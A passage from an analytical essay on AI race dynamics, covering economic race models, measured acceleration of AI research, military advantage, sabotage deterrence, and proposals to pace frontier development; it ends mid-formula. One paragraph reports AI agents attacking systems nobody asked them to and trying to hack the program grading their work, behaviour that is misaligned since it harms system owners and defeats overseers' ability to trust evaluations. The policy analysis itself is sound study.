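Economists have studied a similar problem for ordinary companies, whose research often helps their competitors. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) imagine two firms that sell the same product. The firms first decide how much research to do to lower their production costs, then compete for customers. The *spillover* β is the fraction of the benefit from one firm's research that the other firm also gets. If β is 0.3, research that lowers one firm's unit cost by a dollar lowers the other's by 30 cents.

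When each firm decides for itself, it does this much research:

x = M(2 − β) / (K − (2 − β)(1 + β))

When the two firms decide together on research but still compete for customers, each does this much:

x = M(1 + β) / (K − (1 + β)²)

M is the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial cost of production. K is larger when research gets expensive faster or when extra output pushes the price down more. With M = 1 and K = 9, for instance, the formulas give:

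| Spillover β | Research per firm, deciding separately | Research per firm, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Rivals do less research as spillovers rise, because more of each one's spending strengthens its competitor. Diffusion therefore weakens the incentive to race, since there is less reason to pay to be first if others will get the result cheaply.

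The two columns are equal at a spillover of one half. Below that, a firm's research reduces its competitor's sales, so firms deciding together do less research than firms deciding separately. Above that, the research increases the competitor's sales too, and firms deciding together do more research because they take this benefit into account.

In this model, then, cooperation leads to more research when spillovers are high. That is good for the customers of two manufacturers, but people who call for AI developers to cooperate on safety usually want the opposite. If American and Chinese laboratories pooled their research on making models more capable, they might well advance faster than they do as rivals. An agreement to go slower would have to limit capability research explicitly.

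Diffusion can reduce what each competitor spends on research without slowing the technology. When the spillover β rises from 0.1 to 0.9, each firm in the example does 42 percent less research but benefits more from the other's research. The total cost saving per firm, x(1 + β), is 0.30 in both cases.

Unlike AI companies, the model's firms start out equal, leak knowledge equally to each other, and face no risk of disaster. In AI, copying mostly benefits followers, which should discourage the leader more than it does in the model. But this has not stopped American companies from pushing the frontier forward while Chinese companies trained on the American models' answers.

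How much knowledge leaks also depends on the kind of work and on policy. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted that general, early-stage research usually leaks more than specific development work, and that partners can raise the spillover between them by sharing laboratories. By that reasoning, diffusion would weaken the incentive to look for a breakthrough like the transformer more than the incentive to refine a product.

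### When a small lead makes the follower give up

Unlike the spillover model, a patent race has an end point, because the first firm to make the discovery gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with a race between two firms, one of which begins slightly earlier than the other. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to make research worthwhile for one firm alone, but if both stay in until the end, both can expect to lose money.

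In this race the follower gives up at once, however small the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for continuing to be profitable even against a competitor. It would then certainly stay in, and the follower would have to quit after spending a lot of money for nothing. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the beginning, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

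The result depends on the leader being able to stay ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways that *leapfrogging*, when a follower takes the lead, can keep the follower in the race. If research has two stages, a follower that gets lucky in the first stage can move ahead, and the former leader may then quit. If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

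In the model with delayed information, a firm can move one or two steps in each period, and moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace of one step per period. A follower one step behind sometimes takes the risk of moving two steps, so the leader often has to move two as well. Firms that are level both move two steps if the finish is near enough.

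Suppose the leader is one step from a patent worth 20, the follower is two steps away, and a sprint costs 3. The leader sprints 70 percent of the time, which is just often enough to make chasing no better for the follower than quitting. If the patent is worth 40, the leader has to sprint 85 percent of the time.

Later models gave similar results. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. In their earlier model without that uncertainty, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival.

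Applied to AI, these results suggest that the spread of capabilities intensifies the race. Copying lets a follower stay within a step of the leader using few resources, and rivals compete hardest when they are nearly level. A leader that got far enough ahead might discourage everyone else and then be able to relax. This supports Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best once America has a large advantage.

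The weak point is the assumption that the follower gains nothing by continuing. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if research is worthwhile for both firms whatever happens, no head start can drive either of them out. A government that wants AI for its economy and armed forces has reason to continue even if it never takes the lead, and China did continue from 2023 to 2025 without taking it. The patent models also leave out shared danger, which can give even a leader under pressure a reason to pause, as in the pacing game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

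### Whether racing is always the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice between two countries, A and B, as a table of payoffs. They begin with the case for racing as its supporters see it and then revise one payoff at a time. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them:

| | Neither races | Only A races | Both race | Only B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
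| After counting more of the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the value of winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the *dominant* strategy, meaning that A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

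If a mutual race becomes more dangerous, so that its payoff falls from 2 to 1, both countries still race and end up worse off. Racing is still better than being the only one to hold back. Warnings about the dangers of an AI race are therefore not enough to stop it as long as a country thinks losing would be even worse.

Racing stops being strictly dominant when the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3. Diffusion is part of the argument for this change, because if rivals can steal or distil the leader's models, the leader is less likely to get far enough ahead for a decisive strategic advantage. But the lower payoff only makes A indifferent if B holds back, since A gets 3 either way. Racing is still better for A if B races, so a cautious government would probably still race.

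The last change is cooperation on safety, misuse and verification, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A now does better by holding back if B does too, but still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both countries race or neither does, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

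Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. The order shows that restraint is possible, but the amount of trust it requires depends on the numbers. If mutual restraint has a payoff of 5, A has a higher expected payoff from holding back when it thinks B is more than one-third likely to hold back. If the payoff is 3.5, the order is the same, but A must think B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

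They also argue that a country partly controls these expectations, since racing can push a rival into racing too. They think there was no full race yet in 2025, because governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because an AI catastrophe might be worse than the rival's dominance.

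In this model, the payoff for a country that holds back alone stays at 0 throughout. Diffusion could plausibly raise it because a country that can quickly copy the winner is not helpless, which is also why diffusion could lower enmity in the previous model. If that payoff rose above 1, A would do better to hold back even if B raced, and with the other payoffs in the last row, holding back would become the dominant strategy. This is a further extension of the original argument, and it assumes that a copy arriving months late would still protect the country that waited.

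### What rivals know about each other

The size of the gap between real rivals is disputed, as the estimates for Kimi K3 showed, and the strongest models may be unreleased. In the cases discussed so far, the rivals mostly knew how far apart they were.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise Armstrong's model by adding luck, so that the side with the higher score usually wins but doesn't always. A side's chance of winning is

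1 / (1 + exp(−m × (own score − rival's score)))

where m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small advantage brings victory. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a country wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level is D/e again.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Early work on the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb began to look achievable, American scientists started keeping their results secret and the government funded the work heavily.

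When countries learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart can take more care over safety, while those that are close cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with high enmity, publishing both sides' capabilities made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. The race can be safest when nobody knows even their own capability, because then nobody can tell whether cutting corners would help. In the two-team example from Armstrong's model, with enmity at 1 and capabilities up to 1.5, the risk is 25 percent when neither team knows any capabilities and 52 percent when both teams know both.

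The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Accurate information about the large gap might have prevented the rush. In the competition to launch a satellite, by contrast, the two countries were only four months apart, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme higher priority after Sputnik made Soviet progress public. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

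The spread of capabilities can also give competitors information about each other. When a Chinese company releases a strong open-weight model, anyone can test how capable it is. That should be reassuring if most people think a lead of a few months matters little, because it limits what each side can fear about the other. But if they think the first company to automate AI research will win everything, news that the gap has shrunk to weeks gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Benchmark results that make a follower look closer than it is can have the same effect.

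### When diffusion cools a race and when it heats one

Taken together, the models imply that the same amount of diffusion can have opposite effects under different conditions.

| | Diffusion tends to cool the race if | Diffusion tends to heat the race if |
|---|---|---|
| When copying happens | Rivals can copy the winner's system after it has won | Copying brings rivals close before anyone has won, and is too late afterwards |
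| Why rivals mind losing | They fear what the winner could do with a monopoly | They are hostile for reasons that copying does not change |
| Who benefits | The same few developers | New developers that can also compete for first place |
| How much a small lead decides | Little, and everyone can see that | A great deal, and the rivals know they are close |

When capabilities spread probably matters most. In Armstrong's model, copying before the finish reduces the lead, while expecting to be able to copy the winner afterwards reduces enmity. The safest arrangement would therefore be for the leader to keep its methods secret during the race but convince its rivals that it would share the results. That promise would be hard to believe, since the winner would no longer need anything from the losers.

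Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain that does not rely on such a promise. The follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The bargain can be self-enforcing because both sides keep benefiting from it. But when being first is very valuable, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. Diffusion could therefore make the bargain possible by narrowing a very large gap, or unworkable by narrowing the gap too far.

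A large lead can also increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford and others, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 analysis of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that in milder rivalries the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Diffusion is dangerous in that case because it lets the follower catch up, but between bitter enemies, extending the lead could be dangerous too.

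The most worrying case for AI is one where a follower stays close by copying until the decisive moment and can never catch up afterwards. The leader could then spare almost no time for safety, and each side would have everything to lose. If progress is instead bounded and uneven, followers keep copying after each advance, and a developer that comes second loses little. Distillation narrows the lead in both cases, but whether it also makes losing tolerable depends on how much a developer could do with a few months of exclusive access to the best AI.

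## Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for protecting a lead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people that chip controls had failed. He accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at lower cost. But he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, America and its allies might for a while be the only ones with such systems. Amodei did not know how long that would last, but he thought a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

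The last step carries most of the weight. Without it, a few months' lead is an ordinary commercial advantage.

### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level L months later, and capability doubles every T months. By the time the follower arrives, the leader has gone through another L/T doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A developer six months behind trails by a factor of about 1.4 if capabilities double every year, and by a factor of 64 if they double every month. A headline giving "the gap with China" in months would be the same in both cases.

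Automated research is supposed to move the world from the slow case towards the fast one. The leader builds a model that can do part of its research, which helps it finish the next model sooner, and that model does a larger part of the research. The follower goes through the same stages six months later, but each stage is shorter than the one before, so a six-month lead covers more and more stages.

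For example, suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower is on exactly the same path, six months behind:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 4.8 times |

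Progress couldn't stay on this path, because the number of doublings would become infinite in month 24. It would be limited by a shortage of chips, the time training runs take, or the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find by more than it speeds up the search, the acceleration fades and the gap stops growing. So the argument depends on the acceleration lasting long enough for the gap to matter, not on it lasting forever.

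A claim about doubling also needs a meaningful unit, such as the amount of research work an AI can do in a day. Sixty-four times as much research work might produce far less than sixty-four times as many useful results.

Anthropic describes a second way for a lead to compound, starting with chips. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, so it discovers more algorithmic improvements, and each improvement lets it do more with its existing compute. Automated research would strengthen this feedback loop, because the developer would then use compute to run AI researchers as well as experiments.

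### If copying speeds up too

The calculation so far holds the lag at six months. Faster AI research could also shorten it, since followers can use AI in their research too.

| Lag | One doubling a year | One doubling every three months | One doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The capability gap stays the same size only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. If progress becomes twelve times as fast, a six-month lag has to shrink to about two weeks.

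Some of this would happen without anyone arranging it. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools in their own research, and better tools would help them more. But two weeks is very little time to copy anything. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). A follower also can't distil a model unless it can send it questions. A leader whose models were speeding up its research every month would have good reason to keep the best ones to itself, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Mythos Preview. Copying could therefore slow down just when the leader is moving fastest.

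Theft could erase a lead of a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own burst of self-improvement. If it took fewer precautions, it might even overtake the United States.

A stolen AI researcher still needs chips to run on, however. If the United States has about nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimates, China could run only about a ninth as many copies. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Theft would therefore remove the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI researchers but leave most of its advantage in their number. That would make chip controls more useful once research is automated than they are against distillation today, provided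 that China can't smuggle in chips or rent them abroad.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

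METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

If capability had been doubling once a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would double it roughly every six months. A six-month lead would then be worth a factor of about two, up from 1.4. That is a real increase, but the factor of 64 requires progress twelve times as fast as the original yearly doubling. Compounding also requires the speed to keep rising rather than jump once. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

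The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error) for reasoning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when the company introduced this training in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should be moving about four times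 as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

METR partly agrees about the timing, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The cause matters for a lead because a one-off gain from a new training method spreads to each developer in turn, while a gain from using AI to do AI research goes mainly to whoever has the best AI. The faster progress that scaling01 found at Moonshot and Zhipu since August 2025 would fit the one-off explanation. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising through 2027, that explanation will look much weaker.

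In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) projects superintelligence within a year by assuming that the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see from public models alone. Outsiders, including foreign governments, could therefore be late to notice a lead that had started to compound.

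The leader could be late to notice as well. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A strategy of holding a lead for the critical moment would need closer agreement about when that moment has begun.

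METR's report contains no comparable measurement of any Chinese company, so it cannot show whether the American lead is growing. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks its knowledge would be valuable to rivals. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

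### OpenAI's measurements

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

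*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits trend lines to this record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

A six-month lag was a difference of about 0.01 at the old pace and is about 0.08 at the new one. When the leader reached 0.70, a follower six months behind on the same curve would be at 0.78 and would not yet have the model that started the mathematical breakthroughs. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old pace, but takes less than five months at the new one.

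But the new pace may not last. gw thinks the steep drop came from OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up this stage of training for about two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research, and then used computing power it had not been able to use well before. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the curve will flatten once the backlog is gone. gw does not claim to know that this account is correct, but treats it as the default explanation until there is a better one.

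Loss is also an incomplete measure of who is ahead. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A follower with a worse base model could make up some of the difference in the later stages of training, where distillation also helps. OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code, so rivals could not directly compare their losses with OpenAI's.

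OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The results were uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running models.

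Doubling the success rate does not double the speed of research. Suppose research consisted entirely of such tasks, all equally long, and AI finished its 46 percent instantly. People would still have to do the other 54 percent, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. At 90 percent the limit would be ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last few percent of tasks. A small difference in how much research two rivals have automated could therefore matter little in 2026 but a great deal later, when AI does nearly all of it.

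Research has other limits too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that overall progress will probably be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because there are many potential bottlenecks. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely rapid automation was, but still concluded that it could cause major strategic surprise and that preparations should start.

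### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. When an American company releases a model in 2028 that is as big a step as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead also attracts allies, customers and researchers, who then strengthen it.

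In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap systems abroad. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure. America invented the technology but has no security advantage from it.

America still leads by a few months in Anthropic's bad scenario. The paper supports the idea that a lead can compound, but treats a lead of the present size as too small to rely on. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which somebody has won for good. Someone who thinks three months at the right moment could decide everything would need an argument other than the paper's.

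The scenarios also leave out how China would respond to a growing American lead. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That might be right if China believes it can tolerate the result, but if China expects permanent subordination, it has a reason to act before the lead gets any larger.

### From better models to military superiority

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

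At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years corresponds to the technological gap in the Gulf War. A lead of six months would correspond to only five years of ordinary progress, and a gap that small has rarely decided a war between great powers. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months might be enough depends on even faster progress, in which AI goes from human level to far above it in those months. He suggests that such AI could win through hacking or small drone swarms before anyone had rebuilt an army.

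A more specific version of the military argument concerns nuclear weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) starts with why nuclear powers don't attack each other. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's missiles and submarines in a *counterforce* strike, because any that survived could still devastate the attacker. AI-assisted research might make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The country with better AI could then afford the hardware for a successful strike, while its rival struggled to build countermeasures in time. Aschenbrenner adds that better sensors might find hidden submarines, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

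This is hard to apply to a lead of a few months because FAI expects the savings only in the mid-2030s. A country has to turn ideas into factories, tested weapons and trained units before it can threaten a nuclear force, so a lead from 2027 would have to survive or grow for years. Software is the main exception. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new ability to find vulnerabilities or coordinate drones within weeks, though it would still need to have the drones.

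Destroying a nuclear deterrent also takes near perfection. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher it is 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker's odds could be better or worse if the same mistake would affect many launchers at once. Missile defence could help the attacker, but nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

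That uncertainty is central to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, by the engineer Eric Drexler in AI Prospects. Countries don't know which abilities AI will bring next, how weapons will perform against an enemy that adapts, or what the other side has already stolen or compromised. Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the Volt Typhoon operation was discovered in 2023. A government might have a decisive advantage without knowing it, or wrongly believe it has one.

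Drexler accepts that one side might eventually become clearly superior, and considers this dangerous in itself. A nuclear power that thinks it is about to lose everything may turn to extreme measures, such as a nuclear explosion high above the ocean. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The country might gamble that its enemy would respond in kind rather than destroy cities.

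This is a problem for a leader that hopes to win by intimidation. The rival will give in only if it knows about the advantage, but revealing the advantage early may provoke the rival to attack while it still can. If the leader hides the advantage to avoid an attack, it can't use it to intimidate. A decisive advantage is still possible, but an advantage in AI has to be very large, and fairly secret until late, to outweigh a surviving nuclear force.

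### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would act to stop a lead from compounding. They call the resulting deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either way, the state would prefer to stop the project. It could begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If each great power expects this response, none gains by bidding for sole control, so each should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think a situation like this already exists to some extent, and want governments to make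 it more stable. They suggest making the steps of escalation clear, building large data centres away from cities, and making projects transparent enough that a rival doesn't attack a harmless one.

Under this theory, a lead of a few months doesn't become decisive, because the follower uses those months to end it. The follower can do this without catching up, as long as it can do enough damage to the leader.

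The most common criticism is that the follower may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an AI project gets more capable gradually, and the most important advance may be an algorithm that no satellite can see. METR had staff interviews and internal data for its work at Anthropic, and its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information, and could attack too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

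The threat may also be hard to believe. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, and a government might decide that the risk of escalation is worse than letting its rival get ahead. Covert sabotage is safer, but its effects may be temporary. The victim can restore saved copies of its models, spread training over more sites and improve its security. A leader that is six months ahead keeps most of its lead if sabotage delays it by a month. A country that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its projects, which makes it harder to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

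In the theory's defence, even a modest chance of losing its largest data centres could make a government hesitate to seek dominance openly. Compounding a lead through automated research would take enormous numbers of chips, so the projects most likely to produce a decisive lead would also be among the easiest to find. The threat is weakest against an algorithmic breakthrough that needs few chips or happens too quickly for a rival to respond.

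### Other moments when a few months could count

A short lead could matter even without superintelligence or military dominance. During a crisis, for example over Taiwan, a government might have a cyber capability that its opponent could not yet match or defend against. The advantage would only need to last as long as the crisis. But the opponent would also have a reason to time the start or end of the crisis to suit itself, and nobody can plan an AI breakthrough to coincide with a crisis.

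In a negotiation, the leader can offer access to its technology or agree to limits that restrict it more than they restrict the follower. Aschenbrenner compares this with the nuclear age, when the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. These offers lose value as the follower catches up, so the leader may get a worse deal by waiting. This is an argument for negotiating while the lead exists, even if the lead is temporary.

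The leader can also use a head start for defensive repairs or safety work, and the value of the lead then depends on how long that work takes. If fixing the most important software takes three months, a six-month lead is long enough, and another year adds little for that purpose.

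## How long a leader can slow down, alone or by agreement

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first, and it can use that time to make its models safer. How long it can slow down depends on the catch-up time rather than the lag.

### Amodei's proposals

In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued for protecting the American lead. By September 2026 he also wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within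 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw no good use for the time, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, spent on making models do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* adds that the time could be used to improve security around biology laboratories.

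The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
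3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

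The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic is starting with 14 days on its own, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this could increase over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

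These delays would last weeks, compared with the year or two hoped for in the September essay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that the dangerous stretch will last six more generations of Claude models, which he thinks is optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

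### Who would gain from slower progress

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators paid by people invested in Anthropic would depend on the company. If they earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff, they would soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

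The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Testing requirements cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a limit on everybody's progress keeps the companies in their present order. But if a limit applies only to the strongest models, everyone else can catch up and the leader loses its advantage. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a limit of this kind, and it doesn't seem to have alarmed investors, since Parekh reports that the share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

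Competition can also make a voluntary limit hard to keep. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company commit to a speed limit, with an exception if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Fast diffusion keeps such competitors close, so the company could soon use the exception.

### Why a follower slows down when the leader stops

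The economist Li Gan has calculated how large a leader's budget might be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower on a scale of capability from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates the engineering part of AI research. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months at full speed to get from one to the other. The follower's progress each month is

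own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

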